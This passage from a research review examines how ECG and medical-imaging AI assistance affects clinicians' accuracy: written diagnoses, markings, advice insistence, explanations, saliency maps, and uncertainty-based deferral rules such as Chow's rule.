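The written diagnosis raised accuracy significantly compared with no help (p = 0.009). The markings did not (p = 0.678), but the experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect. Only 21 physicians had accuracy data, and the published p-values imply a 95% confidence interval for the markings' effect from about a 6-point drop in accuracy to a 25-point gain.

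The comparison also favours the written diagnosis, because it was always correct and a physician could get a perfect score by copying it. With a marking, the physician still has to work out what is wrong with the segment. If the software marked the stretch before each QRS complex in a patient with AF, for example, a doctor could look at it without realising that a P wave should be there. The markings drew the physicians' eyes, but those who spent more time on the relevant segments were no more accurate.

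Perhaps more surprisingly, the physicians lost a fifth of the marks even when they were given the correct diagnosis. Grundgeiger and colleagues suggest that some rejected it because they could not find the evidence for it on the trace. Incomplete answers, which earned only half a mark, probably also contributed. The experiment cannot show over-reliance because the help was never wrong, so a physician who trusted the software blindly would have looked like the best reader in the study.

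The physicians felt most autonomous without help and least autonomous with the markings, a significant difference. Many found the markings distracting and hard to ignore, or said they disrupted their usual way of reading an ECG. Yet 14 of the 23 liked the written diagnosis best. The other nine split five to four between the markings and the plain trace, though the paper's text and table differ on which got five. Most of the physicians therefore wanted help even though they felt more autonomous without it, so a developer who had asked only about autonomy would have wrongly concluded that they wanted none.

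### Adding markings to the diagnosis

Grundgeiger and colleagues thought that a diagnosis with markings might work better than either alone, since the markings would show physicians where to find the evidence. They tested this in a larger, preregistered experiment, whose abstract appears in the University of Würzburg's *¿Hola qué tal?* (2026). Physicians got a written diagnosis with or without markings, either immediately or after they had first looked at the ECG without help. All four kinds of help improved accuracy, and the kinds with markings improved it most.

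The only figures available are second-hand, from OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a consultancy's summary of the paper. It reports 57% accuracy for 58 physicians without help. With immediate help, accuracy was 75% without markings and 76% with them. When help came in a second stage, after the physicians had read the trace, accuracy was 70% without markings and 78% with them. If these figures are right, markings added one point when they appeared immediately and eight points when they appeared after a first reading. That would fit the earlier complaint that markings disrupt a doctor's reading routine, since they would disrupt it less once the doctor had finished it.

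The physicians felt most competent and secure with two-stage help, and the abstract also reports the shortest diagnosis times for it. OwnYourAI gives these times as 57 and 65 seconds, compared with 85 seconds without help. This is odd, because reading an ECG alone and then again with help should take at least as long as reading it alone. The reported times may cover only the second stage, or the physicians may have hurried through the first because they knew help was coming.

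As before, the help was always correct. The University of Würzburg's *Clinician-AI Protocols* describes plans for another experiment with more realistic cases and help of varying reliability. The markings also came from people who knew the right answer, while a real network's saliency map may highlight something irrelevant. *Effects of AI and Explainable AI in Myocardial Infarction Detection* should be a better test of such maps. It describes a plan to give about 50 physicians and students a network's estimated probability of a heart attack, and another 50 the same estimate with Grad-CAM highlights.

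### On request, by default or already filled in

Software can also vary in how insistently it offers advice. Goutier, Dege and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Medical Decision-Making through Human-AI Collaboration*, compared four levels of insistence in an online experiment at the Technical University of Darmstadt:

- The participant sees no advice.
- The participant sees advice only after requesting it.
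- The advice appears by default.
- The advice appears and the software has already entered it in the answer form.

The 58 participants included 25 paramedics, five medical students, four other medical staff and 24 people listed as "other". With advice from a simulated AI, they classified 16 single-lead ECGs, each 30 seconds long, as normal rhythm, AF or another rhythm. For half of the participants, the advice was more insistent on ECGs where the researchers expected the AI to be better than people, and less insistent where they expected people to be better. The other half got the same kinds of advice, but matched to ECGs at random.

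| ECGs | Matched advice | Random advice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75.4% | 66.9% | 8.5 points |
| Difficult | 29.3% | 20.3% | 9.0 points |
| All | 52.4% | 43.5% | 8.9 points |

Goutier and colleagues report that matching improved accuracy by 20%. This is a relative gain, from 43.5% to 52.4%, or 8.9 percentage points. The p-value of 0.0035 probably overstates the certainty of this result, because it comes from a one-sided test that pooled all the answers and treated them as independent, although each participant gave 16. If a few stronger readers happened to be in the matched group, each would have raised its score through 16 answers.

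Both groups got all four kinds of advice, so the experiment tests the matching rather than any one kind of advice. Goutier and colleagues don't report separate results for advice on request and pre-filled answers, so we can't tell which works better.

On difficult ECGs, both groups were right less than a third of the time, which is worse than guessing among the three rhythms. The researchers' definition of difficulty probably explains much of this. They measured how much the gaps between heartbeats varied by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps by their mean. An ECG was difficult if this figure was unusual for its diagnosis, such as AF with fairly regular gaps, so the obvious answer would often be wrong. They also counted every ECG with another rhythm as difficult.

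This definition works in an experiment but not in a hospital, because the software would need the diagnosis to determine whether the gaps were unusual for that diagnosis. A hospital system would need another way to predict which ECGs people are likely to misread. Goutier and colleagues suggest investigating whether AI models can learn to recognise them.

Insistence is also a drawback when the advice is wrong. One example is the woman of 70 whose extra atrial beats the software mislabelled as AF. People misread ECGs with irregular rhythms like hers, so a matched system might well press its advice on her doctor. If it filled in "atrial fibrillation" in advance, the doctor would have to notice the mistake and delete the answer, whereas a doctor who had to request advice might never have seen it.

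Goutier and colleagues also tried to improve AI performance on the ECGs that people find difficult. They trained two networks on equal numbers of ECGs, one of them mainly on difficult ECGs. That network was right on 72.2% of difficult test ECGs, compared with 69.6% for the other. Both networks did slightly worse on easy ECGs (67.2% and 66.0%), whereas people did better on them. The difference between the networks is small and may be due to chance, but the contrast with people suggests that a network could help most on the ECGs that people find hardest. The participants never saw either network's advice, so the experiment does not show whether they would have followed it.

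### Patient information instead of a diagnosis

Some of the English clinicians distrusted automated diagnoses because the software lacks context. Software can instead give doctors the context and leave the diagnosis to them. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built a system that does this at a hospital in Tianjin, China, and describe it in *Impact of automatic acquisition of key clinical information*. It searches the patient's records for facts that could explain something on the ECG, such as medication, blood tests, ultrasound findings and earlier diagnoses, and lists them next to the trace.

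Five cardiologists and 14 trainees read 50 ECGs without this information, then read them again with it two weeks later. The researchers did not tell them that the ECGs were the same. Average accuracy rose from 30.2% to 36.2% (p = 0.002). Accuracy was low partly because the ECGs came from cardiology inpatients and many showed more than one problem.

Trainees' accuracy rose significantly, from 24.3% to 30.9%. Cardiologists' accuracy rose from 46.8% to 51.2%, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.307). With only five cardiologists, this result doesn't show that the information is useless to experts. Most of their gain came from one cardiologist, who got nine more ECGs right the second time, while the other four together gained two.

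The doctors always read the ECGs without the information first, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. A group that read the ECGs twice without the information would have shown how much, and would have helped to explain why the cardiologists changed so many answers. On average, the cardiologists corrected 9.4 wrong answers but replaced 7.2 right ones with wrong ones, compared with 6.9 and 4.0 for trainees. The information may have misled the cardiologists, or they may have read some difficult ECGs differently on another day.

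Patient information can bias a reader much as a suggested diagnosis can. Guo and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Hatala, in which a correct patient history improved doctors' ECG readings and a misleading one made them worse, especially among junior doctors. The Tianjin system's list could also include a preliminary heart diagnosis, which makes the difference between information and advice less clear.

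An experiment on time-critical medical decisions other than ECG readings gives some reason to doubt that information alone is enough to improve accuracy. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), clinicians who saw an AI's summary of the patient's information were not significantly more accurate than those without AI support (p = 0.33). Accuracy did differ across the three conditions (p = 0.01), apparently because clinicians did better when the AI also gave recommendations.

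### How much would wrong advice cost?

A correct written diagnosis raised accuracy by about 24 points in Würzburg, while patient information raised it by six in Tianjin. The two gains are not directly comparable, because the studies used different doctors and ECGs and only the Würzburg help was always correct. A real classifier would sometimes be wrong, which would reduce its advantage over patient information.

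A rough calculation suggests that diagnostic software could make many mistakes before it did more harm than good. Suppose doctors get 56% of ECGs right alone and 80% with a correct diagnosis, as in Würzburg, and make the extreme assumption that they misread every ECG the software gets wrong. If the software is wrong 10% of the time, they would get 72% right (0.9 × 80%). Their accuracy would fall to 56%, the same as without help, only if the software was wrong 30% of the time (0.7 × 80%). This assumes that doctors would accept correct diagnoses just as readily after seeing the software make mistakes. It also treats all errors as equally harmful, but a tool that rarely erred could still do more harm than good if it caused doctors to miss heart attacks.

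We also don't know how well the 80% figure would apply to other physicians and ECGs, since it comes from only 21 physicians and nine ECGs. Testing more physicians on the same nine would not show whether the result applies to other ECGs. The follow-up's similar figures make it more believable that correct diagnoses help readers a lot. The evidence is much weaker on whether markings add to that benefit, and on whether the software should vary how forcefully it presents its diagnoses.

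Advice on request is popular but largely untested. The English clinicians wanted it, and Grundgeiger and colleagues suggested it in 2025 so that physicians could first read the ECG in their usual way. But doctors would have to recognise when they need help, and in Brno their confidence was only weakly related to how well they had read the ECG. A doctor who confidently misreads an ECG has no reason to ask for advice. Two-stage help avoids this problem because it appears after every first reading, however confident the doctor is.

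## When do explanations help clinicians, and when do they mislead them?

The written explanations in Siena made no clear difference to how well doctors read ECGs, and the Würzburg experiments did not establish whether markings help. Results from other medical tasks are mixed. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review, covers 13 studies that measured the effect of explanations on performance. Explanations improved performance in five studies, made no difference in six and made it worse in two.

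Several experiments with chest X-rays, ultrasound scans and photographs of skin were much larger than the ECG experiments in Siena and Würzburg. Their figures don't apply directly to ECGs, but the experiments suggest possible reasons why the results vary. Explanations may persuade people whether or not the AI is right. They may help only when checking them takes less work than solving the case. They may also help novices find features that experts already see.

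### Persuasion

Xu and colleagues' dermatology experiment provides the clearest evidence of persuasion, though among members of the public, not physicians. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that the experiment appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. The figures below come from the 2025 preprint.

Members of the public judged the 12 photographs of moles and melanomas with help from an AI that was right on ten and wrong on two. Some people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw a Grad-CAM map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a justification written by a language model. The table shows how many percentage points their accuracy rose or fell with the AI's help.

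| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Also a Grad-CAM map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Also similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Also a written justification | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The explanations that helped most when the AI was right did the most harm when it was wrong. Compared with showing the AI's answer alone, written justifications added 4.8 points when the AI was right and subtracted 6.5 points when it was wrong. They helped overall because the AI was right on five photographs in six. If people responded the same way to a worse AI, the justifications would do more harm than good once it was right less than about 58% of the time.

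The language model rarely described signs that were absent, but it often cited signs that were only partly present or hard to see. In one case it supported a wrong diagnosis of melanoma by noting that the two halves of an atypical but harmless mole did not match. Someone without medical training could look at the photograph, see the mismatch and conclude that the AI was right.

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) found a similar problem among people with medical training. The study recruited 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not radiologists. Each participant judged 80 X-rays, and for each one the AI suggested a finding such as pneumonia. Participants saw the suggestion alone for 20 X-rays, with a Grad-CAM map for another 20, with a written explanation for another 20, and with both for the remaining 20. The AI was right 70% of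 the time.

Three radiologists rated how much of each explanation was factually correct, separately from whether the AI's finding was right. Kayser and colleagues split the explanations at the median rating and named the four combinations of high or low rating and right or wrong finding. The ECG examples in the table are invented.

| AI's finding | Explanation | Name | Equivalent for an AF reading |
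|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Less correct | Revealing | "No P waves", on a trace with obvious P waves |
| Wrong | More correct | Misleading | "Irregular rhythm", on a trace with extra atrial beats |
| Right | Less correct | Confusing | "Regular rhythm", on a trace with true AF |
| Right | More correct | Convincing | "Irregular rhythm without P waves", on a trace with true AF |

Across all the X-rays, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four displays. When the AI was wrong, though, participants who saw only a written explanation were 6.2 points less accurate than those who saw only a map, and 7.3 points less accurate than those who saw both. In the misleading cases, the text made them about 10 points more likely to agree with the AI than if they had seen no explanation.

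When the AI was right but its explanation was poor, participants were 6.6 points more accurate with text alone than with a map alone, apparently because a poor text was less likely than a poor map to make them reject a correct finding. So text made people more inclined to agree with the AI in both situations.

Text and map together worked best in the revealing and convincing cases, where the explanation was about as good as the advice. The combination raised accuracy by 6.3 points compared with no explanation. In the misleading and confusing cases, it lowered accuracy by 3.9 points (p = 0.06), and a map alone lowered it by 4.9. Clinicians can't choose to see only the explanations that are about as good as the advice, so whether a hospital benefits depends on how often its software produces them. Kayser and colleagues made many comparisons, so some of the smaller differences may be due to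 chance.

The participants' preferences were a poor guide to what protected them from errors. On average, they ranked text alone first and maps alone last, below having no explanation. They also thought the AI that showed only maps was 17% less accurate than the one that showed only text, although the researchers had given both the same accuracy.

### Warning signs that clinicians missed

An explanation could protect clinicians by exposing a bad model. For example, a map that highlighted electrical hum from a faulty ECG machine should lead a cardiologist to distrust the network. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues used chest X-rays to test whether such a warning works (*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, 2023).

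One study recruited 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in 13 US states. The participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were as causes. Two cases had no AI predictions and another six did, and for three of those six the researchers deliberately used a biased model. Half of the participants also saw maps of the image regions that influenced the model's predictions.

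One of the biased models was supposed to detect pneumonia but had learned to predict the patient's age. According to Michigan Engineering, the model's maps highlighted features such as the collarbones and vertebrae, which have nothing to do with pneumonia.

| | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The changes are relative to an accuracy of 73.0% without AI. The maps reduced the harm from the biased models by 2.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a 2.7-point increase in harm to a 7.2-point reduction. Even with a 7.2-point reduction, clinicians would have been about four points less accurate than without AI.

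Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected participants to notice such obvious mistakes and stop relying on the model. Perhaps the participants did not know what the colours meant, or did not look at them for long. Radiologists might have done better.

This result is hard to explain by persuasion alone. If every explanation made advice more convincing, the maps should have made the biased model more harmful, but they did not. Together with Kayser and colleagues' results, this suggests that maps are less persuasive than text but often fail to alert clinicians to wrong advice.

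Maps may also add little when a model works normally. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a SmoothGrad map. The last increase was not statistically significant.

### Does expertise protect clinicians?

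In Xu and colleagues' study, primary care physicians had a harder task than the public, who only had to choose between two diagnoses. AI advice raised the share of photographs on which the physicians' first diagnosis was right by 25.8 percentage points when it came without an explanation and by 17.7 points when it came with a written justification. The physicians' accuracy barely changed when the AI was wrong, which Xu and colleagues describe as resilience.

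These results do not firmly support either conclusion that Zewe draws in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, that clinicians did best with only the AI's prediction and that they were not "tripped up" by its mistakes. The 8.1-point gap between the two kinds of advice could easily be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from 20.7 points in favour of the bare prediction to 4.4 points in favour of the justification. Physicians may have seemed resilient partly because they were right only 11.5% of the time on their own, which left few correct answers that a wrong suggestion could change. The public started at about 70%, so wrong suggestions could change far more of their correct answers.

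A better comparison is with 320 medical students who did the same task as the physicians. The students relied on the AI more, and the share who were right only where the AI was right was 6.7 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 13.0). In Zewe's article, Xu suggests that clinicians check the AI against a diagnosis they already have in mind, whereas lay people use the explanation to form an opinion. This is plausible, but the experiment did not record how participants reasoned.

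The written justifications may also have helped physicians recognize when they were likely to be wrong. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with the justifications, compared with 0.08 when they worked without AI. Physicians who recognize a likely error can ask a colleague, even if the explanation has not improved their own diagnosis.

Experts could still gain less than novices from a good explanation, because they already see what it points to. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) cites an X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which explanations helped physicians who were not specialists in the task but did not significantly help specialists. The Siena readers showed a slight tendency in the same direction.

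Nicolson and colleagues' own experiment, at Oxford, suggests that expertise is a less reliable guide. Nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar used 65 ultrasound images to estimate how far pregnancies had progressed, first alone, then with a model's estimate, and finally with an explanation as well. The model, a prototype network, explained its estimates by showing parts of the scan beside similar parts of scans from its training data. The clinicians' average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the estimate, and to 14.3 with the explanation. The last improvement could be due to chance (p = 0.6).

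Individual clinicians differed widely from the averages. One clinician's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98% of images after the explanations appeared, while another's dropped from 97% to 69%. Some clinicians made larger errors with explanations than without. Age, experience and earlier opinions of AI did not predict who would benefit, but with ten participants, only a very strong predictor could have been detected. Clinicians who said afterwards that the explanations had helped tended to improve (a correlation of −0.74 between perceived helpfulness and the change in error).

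The clinicians who improved may not have understood anything about the model's mistakes, because the model's average error was only 9.4 days and they could improve simply by copying it more often. Sonographers had good reason to defer to the model, since they normally date a pregnancy by taking measurements and had no training in judging it by eye. No group did the final round without explanations, so some of the individual gains and losses may be ordinary variation.

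A larger melanoma experiment found a similar spread. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, explanations raised the average balanced accuracy (the mean of sensitivity and specificity) of 76 dermatologists from 79.9% to 82.7%, a statistically significant gain. But only 34 improved, while 20 did worse and 22 stayed the same. Since all were dermatologists, the result also counts against the idea that explanations help only novices.

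### The cost of checking

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people accept wrong advice when it seems too much trouble to check. On this account, an explanation helps if it makes checking much easier than solving the problem from scratch. They tested this with mazes because they could make a maze harder without requiring special knowledge.

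The 731 participants, recruited online, had to find which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit, usually with 80% accuracy. Some participants also saw a highlighted path from the start to the suggested exit. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could spot the mistake.

In small and medium mazes, the highlighted path did not clearly change how often people accepted wrong answers. In the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares), people accepted fewer wrong answers when they saw the path. A written list of the same steps ("left, up, right") did not help, presumably because it was tedious to follow. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct one earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

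Fok and Weld (2023, *In Search of Verifiability*) argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer. Their table of earlier research lists 29 results. They judge that the explanation made verification possible in five of these, and in all five, people and AI together did better than either alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people needed only the AI's answers and confidence scores to achieve it.

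Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were known, which weakens the evidence for this pattern. Only one of the 29 results, on treating sepsis, concerns a medical decision. A person can also usually check a maze solution with certainty, whereas many diagnoses remain uncertain even after a careful look.

The melanoma experiments come closer to clinical practice. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023) describes a system that looks for named characteristics of melanoma and makes the diagnosis if it finds at least two. It names each one it finds and outlines it on the image, so a dermatologist can check whether it is really there. If the later experiment with 76 dermatologists used a similar display, its gain of 2.8 points is consistent with the idea that explanations help because clinicians can check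 them. However, the 2023 experiment also found that explanations increased dermatologists' trust and confidence, so some of the later gain could have come from persuasion.

### What can a reader check on an ECG?

Suppose the software reports a long PR interval and gives "PR interval 240 ms" as the reason. At the usual paper speed of 25 millimetres per second, that is six small squares from the start of the P wave to the start of the QRS complex, and the normal limit is five. A doctor can count the squares in a few seconds, and a correct measurement confirms the diagnosis.

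But doctors also count squares when they make this diagnosis unaided, so the explanation saves hardly any work for someone who always measures the PR interval. It should help more if the doctor is in a hurry and would not have measured the interval at all.

"No P waves" is harder to check. A doctor who sees a clear P wave before every QRS complex can reject the claim at once. To confirm it, the doctor has to search the leads, which is a large part of diagnosing AF. For the 70-year-old woman with extra atrial beats, noise hid some of the P waves, so even rejecting the claim could take a while.

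Her ECG also shows that a doctor can confirm an explanation and still be misled by it. If the software calls it AF because of an "irregular rhythm", the doctor will find that the rhythm is irregular, although the extra beats are the cause. The doctor needs a reason that would distinguish AF from other causes of an irregular rhythm.

A saliency map highlights parts of the ECG without stating what is wrong with them, so it gives the doctor no statement to check. A doctor who finds a highlighted ST segment normal hasn't refuted the map, because the highlighting doesn't mean that the segment is raised. The map may save the doctor some searching, but judging the segment takes as much effort as before. This could be why markings drew doctors' eyes in Würzburg without clearly making their readings more accurate.

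When the software predicts that the heart is pumping weakly, a cardiologist has even less to check. The software could add an accurate measurement, such as QRS width, but this would not tell the cardiologist whether the ejection fraction was low. At the bedside, an explanation of such a prediction can therefore do little except make the cardiologist more or less willing to accept it.

More willingness to accept the model's readings might still be an improvement if the model is better than the cardiologist, as EchoNext was. Fok and Weld similarly argue that when rules require a human to decide even though the AI is more accurate, explanations can bring the pair closer to the AI's accuracy because they tend to make people trust it. Telling the cardiologist how accurate the model is might work just as well, without suggesting that anyone can verify an individual prediction.

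The Siena results do not fit neatly with the idea that explanations help when doctors can check them. Doctors there could compare statements such as "absence of P waves" with the trace, yet the correctness of an explanation had no clear effect by itself. Perhaps checking the statements was as much work as reading the ECG. But researchers could say this after any disappointing result, so a fair test would have to measure the effort of checking in advance. They could time doctors as they check different kinds of explanation, then test whether the kinds that are quickest to check also best help doctors spot wrong readings. The experiments in Siena and Würzburg did not do this.

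If explanations help by letting clinicians check the AI's reading, faithfulness also matters less than one might expect. If "PR interval 240 ms" is true and leads a doctor to the right diagnosis, it has helped, even if the network arrived at its reading in some other way. Fok and Weld accept this for single decisions. An unfaithful explanation would be a serious problem for someone trying to find out what the network had learned.

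### Should software have to explain itself?

Jabbour and colleagues note that regulatory guidance has called for explanations to limit the harm from AI errors. The experiments give little support for relying on explanations at the bedside. Maps did not clearly protect clinicians from a biased model, and written explanations made wrong advice on X-rays more convincing. Explanations also take time, and Kayser and colleagues' participants spent 36 seconds on an X-ray without an explanation and about 43 seconds with a written one.

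Critics of requiring explanations would put the effort into validation instead, testing a model thoroughly on patients from its own hospital and from others. Nicolson and colleagues quote researchers who call this a more direct way to achieve what people want from explanations. For example, a network that recognised AF by one machine's hum would probably do badly at a hospital without that machine, and testers could discover this without an explanation map.

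People who want explanations can reply that an explanation might show testers why the network failed, perhaps before they had data from a second hospital. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* gives the example of a model that predicted deaths in intensive care. Examining the model showed that a priest's visit was a strong predictor of death. The model could have scored well in tests, because priests do visit dying patients, but its predictions might have been wrong wherever visiting customs changed. Researchers have also used saliency maps and other methods to examine models that detected COVID-19 on chest images.

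Auditors can use such evidence better than clinicians, because they can compare many maps. A clinician sees one patient's map and has a diagnosis to make. Someone who looked through a few hundred of the maps in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment would probably notice that a model meant to detect pneumonia kept highlighting bones. But this advantage depends on explanations being faithful to the model, and tests on ECG networks found that maps varied greatly in how faithful they were. Nicolson and colleagues also cite research in which explanations were ineffective at exposing misleading patterns a model had learned. Auditing has had successes, but an auditor may still miss faults.

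There is less evidence that explanations can teach clinicians. Fok and Weld suggest that people could learn new patterns from a model that outperforms them and then use them on their own. On ECGs, trainees might learn to look for P waves if the software kept pointing to where they should be. To test this, researchers would have to give some trainees explanations for a few weeks, then compare how they and the other trainees read ECGs without AI. The experiments by Xu, Kayser, Jabbour, Nicolson and their colleagues measured performance on the cases in each study, so they can't show whether participants learned anything lasting.

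An explanation may also help someone contest a decision. Fok and Weld mention the "right to explanation" associated with the European Union's data protection law, particularly for automated decisions with serious legal or financial effects. The need for an explanation of the software's reading is less obvious when a doctor over-reads the ECG, because the patient can ask the doctor to justify the diagnosis. It is more pressing if software alone decides who gets an early scan. A patient whose score fell just below the threshold would want to know what had lowered it, and whether the recording was good enough to use.

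This argument is mainly about fairness, so a trial showing no gain in accuracy would not refute it. But a fluent explanation unrelated to the score would harm the patient, who might spend the appeal disputing a reason the software never used. The experiments on clinicians' accuracy provide no evidence that explanations help such appeals succeed.

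## How does a classifier decide which ECGs to hand back?

Clinicians who are given an explanation still have to find the software's mistakes themselves, and in experiments they often missed those mistakes. With deferral, the software hands clinicians the ECGs it is most likely to misread. This requires an estimate of how likely each reading is to be wrong and a rule for when that chance is too high.

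### When is a review worth its cost?

The oldest such rule comes from C. K. Chow, who proposed it in 1957 for machines that read printed characters. Under Chow's rule, software defers when the expected cost of an error exceeds the cost of a review:

(1 − p) × E > R

Whether the software should defer to a clinician depends on how likely its reading is to be wrong, and on how bad a wrong reading is compared with using a clinician's time for a review. If a wrong reading is considered ten times as bad as a review, the software should defer whenever the chance of an error is above 10%.

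The software mislabelled the 70-year-old woman's extra atrial beats as AF with a score of 0.62, and correctly labelled the 74-year-old man's AF with a score of 0.93. If these scores are true probabilities, her label has a 38% chance of being wrong and his has a 7% chance, so the software should hand her ECG back and report his.

The two kinds of error may not be equally harmful. Missing AF can lead to a stroke, while a false label can lead to unnecessary blood thinners. Suppose a hospital considers a missed case as bad as having to review 20 ECGs, and a false label as bad as having to review five. The software should then report AF only when the score is above 0.8, and report its absence only when the score is below 0.05. Hospitals rarely have agreed figures for these comparisons, so developers tend to set something easier to measure, such as the share of ECGs to defer.

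Two numbers describe the result: coverage, which is the share of ECGs the software reads itself, and the error rate among those ECGs. Suppose the software would misread 100 of 1,000 ECGs if it read them all. It defers 200, including 60 of those 100. Coverage is then 80%, and the error rate falls from 10% to 5%, because the software misreads 40 of the 800 ECGs it still reads. Deferring 200 at random would have left the error rate at about 10%.

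Error rates and deferral rates need to be read together, because software can usually lower its error rate by deferring more. *A Novel Deep Ensemble Method for Selective Classification of Electrocardiograms* (Argha, Alinejad-Rokny and colleagues, 2024) reports that letting an AF detector for single-lead recordings abstain raised its sensitivity from 83.5% to 92.8%. That gain would be impressive if the detector abstained on 5% of recordings, but much less so if it abstained on 40%. Part of any such gain also arises because an AF recording that the software defers no longer counts as a miss.

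*Deep Neural Networks for ECG-Based Pulse Detection during Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* describes networks that judge from a few seconds of ECG whether a patient in cardiac arrest has regained a pulse. When the networks answered in only 95% of cases, balanced accuracy rose by more than one percentage point, and when they answered in only 80%, it rose by more than four. Deferral adds little work here because nobody has to review the ECG. Rescuers continue chest compressions until the software gives a reliable answer.

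### Estimating the chance of error

Chow's rule requires true probabilities, which a network's scores often aren't. An editorial by de Jaegere, Lumens and Bruining (2021), *The 12-lead surface electrocardiogram*, summarises an experiment in which an ordinary network was roughly 30% over- or underconfident. It was more often overconfident on small datasets and underconfident on large ones.

Researchers use the expected calibration error to measure how closely a network's confidence matches its accuracy. They group ECGs by the network's confidence, compare the average confidence in each group with the share of correct readings, and average the gaps. If the average confidence in a group is 90% and 80% of the readings are correct, the gap is 10 percentage points.

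A network can also give a high confidence score to an ECG unlike any in its training data. A single score doesn't reveal this difference, so researchers produce several scores for the same ECG and check whether they agree. There are two common ways to produce these scores.

Repeated dropout uses one network. Many networks are trained with dropout, which switches off a random selection of units at each step so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any one of them. Dropout normally stops when training ends. In repeated dropout it stays on, so the same ECG gets a slightly different score on each run.

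An ensemble uses several networks trained on the same ECGs from different random starting weights. Their predictions tend to agree on ECGs like those in the training data and are less likely to agree on others. An ensemble takes more computing than dropout because it requires training several networks.

In both cases, the software averages the scores to get its reading and uses their spread to estimate its uncertainty. Entropy can split this uncertainty into two parts. For a list of probabilities p, one for each possible diagnosis c, the entropy is

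H(p) = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c)

For a choice between AF and no AF, it runs from 0 when the software is certain to 1 when the score is 0.5. With M runs or networks, which give the lists p₁ to p_M,

total uncertainty = H(average of p₁ to p_M)

data uncertainty = average of H(p₁) to H(p_M)

model uncertainty = total uncertainty − data uncertainty

Data uncertainty comes from the recording, for example from noise or a borderline pattern, and more training would not remove it. Model uncertainty arises when the network has not learned enough about a kind of ECG, and training on more ECGs of that kind should reduce it.

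Suppose four networks read the woman's ECG. If all four give AF a score of 0.62, the total uncertainty is 0.96, and all of it is data uncertainty. If two give 0.95 and two give 0.29, the average score and the total uncertainty stay the same, but only 0.58 of the total is data uncertainty. The other 0.38 is model uncertainty, because the networks' scores differ. Recording the ECG again might help in the first case, but even a cleaner recording might change nothing in the second.

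In practice the two parts are hard to separate. Zhang, Di and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Bayesian Neural Network for Cardiac Arrhythmia Classification with Rejection*, found a correlation of 0.79 between them on 12-lead ECGs. Neither part can reveal a mistake that all the runs share. If the training data contained few traces like the woman's, all four networks might label hers AF with high confidence.

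### Which ECGs come out as uncertain?

Zhang and colleagues ran each ECG through their network 50 times with dropout on to estimate its uncertainty. The network's average F1 score across nine classes was 0.66 when it read every ECG and 0.87 when it read only the 45% with the lowest uncertainty. To get the higher score, a hospital would have to send the other 55% to a clinician.

A cardiologist then reviewed 60 of the network's mistakes. In the 30 with the highest data uncertainty, the main cause was noise, such as strong interference or a drifting baseline. In the 30 with the lowest, the main cause was problems with the labels. Sometimes the cardiologist preferred the network's diagnosis to the official one, and sometimes the patient had two conditions and the label named only one. Some confident "errors" may therefore not be errors, so published error rates can make deferral look worse than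 it is.

In an earlier and much larger study, *Uncertainty estimation for deep learning-based automated analysis of 12-lead electrocardiograms*, Vranken, van de Leur and colleagues (2021) tested six methods of estimating uncertainty on 526,656 ECGs from three datasets. The methods that modelled both kinds of uncertainty did best, and accuracy on the remaining ECGs rose as the software referred more of the uncertain ones to a physician. Cardiologists also agreed less with one another on the ECGs for which the networks' classifications were uncertain (p < 0.001).

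This suggests that the uncertainty estimates pick out ECGs that really are difficult. But it also means the software hands back the ECGs that cardiologists are least sure how to read, so a simulation that assumes the physician always reads them correctly will overestimate the benefit of handing them back.

Uncertainty also rises when the type of recording changes. *From clinic to couch* (2026), an abstract from the Charité hospital in Berlin, compares resting ECGs from clinics, long-term recordings, and ECGs that patients record at home with a few non-standard leads. Networks trained mostly on one type often did worse on another, and when they did, their uncertainty, measured by repeated dropout, was consistently higher.

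### Is the clinician more likely to be right?

Chow's rule applies a fixed penalty to each review, on the assumption that the reviewer will give the right answer. That assumption is a poor fit for diagnoses that no reader can see on the trace, such as a low ejection fraction, because a cardiologist reading the same ECG will probably do no better than the classifier.

Learning to defer replaces the fixed penalty for handing back an ECG with a comparison. For each ECG, the software estimates its own chance of being right and the clinician's, and defers if the clinician's is higher. On a noisy trace, the network might have a 60% chance of recognising AF and the clinician 90%, so the software should defer. When the network is unsure about the ejection fraction, it might still have a 70% chance of being right and the clinician only 55%, so the software should answer.

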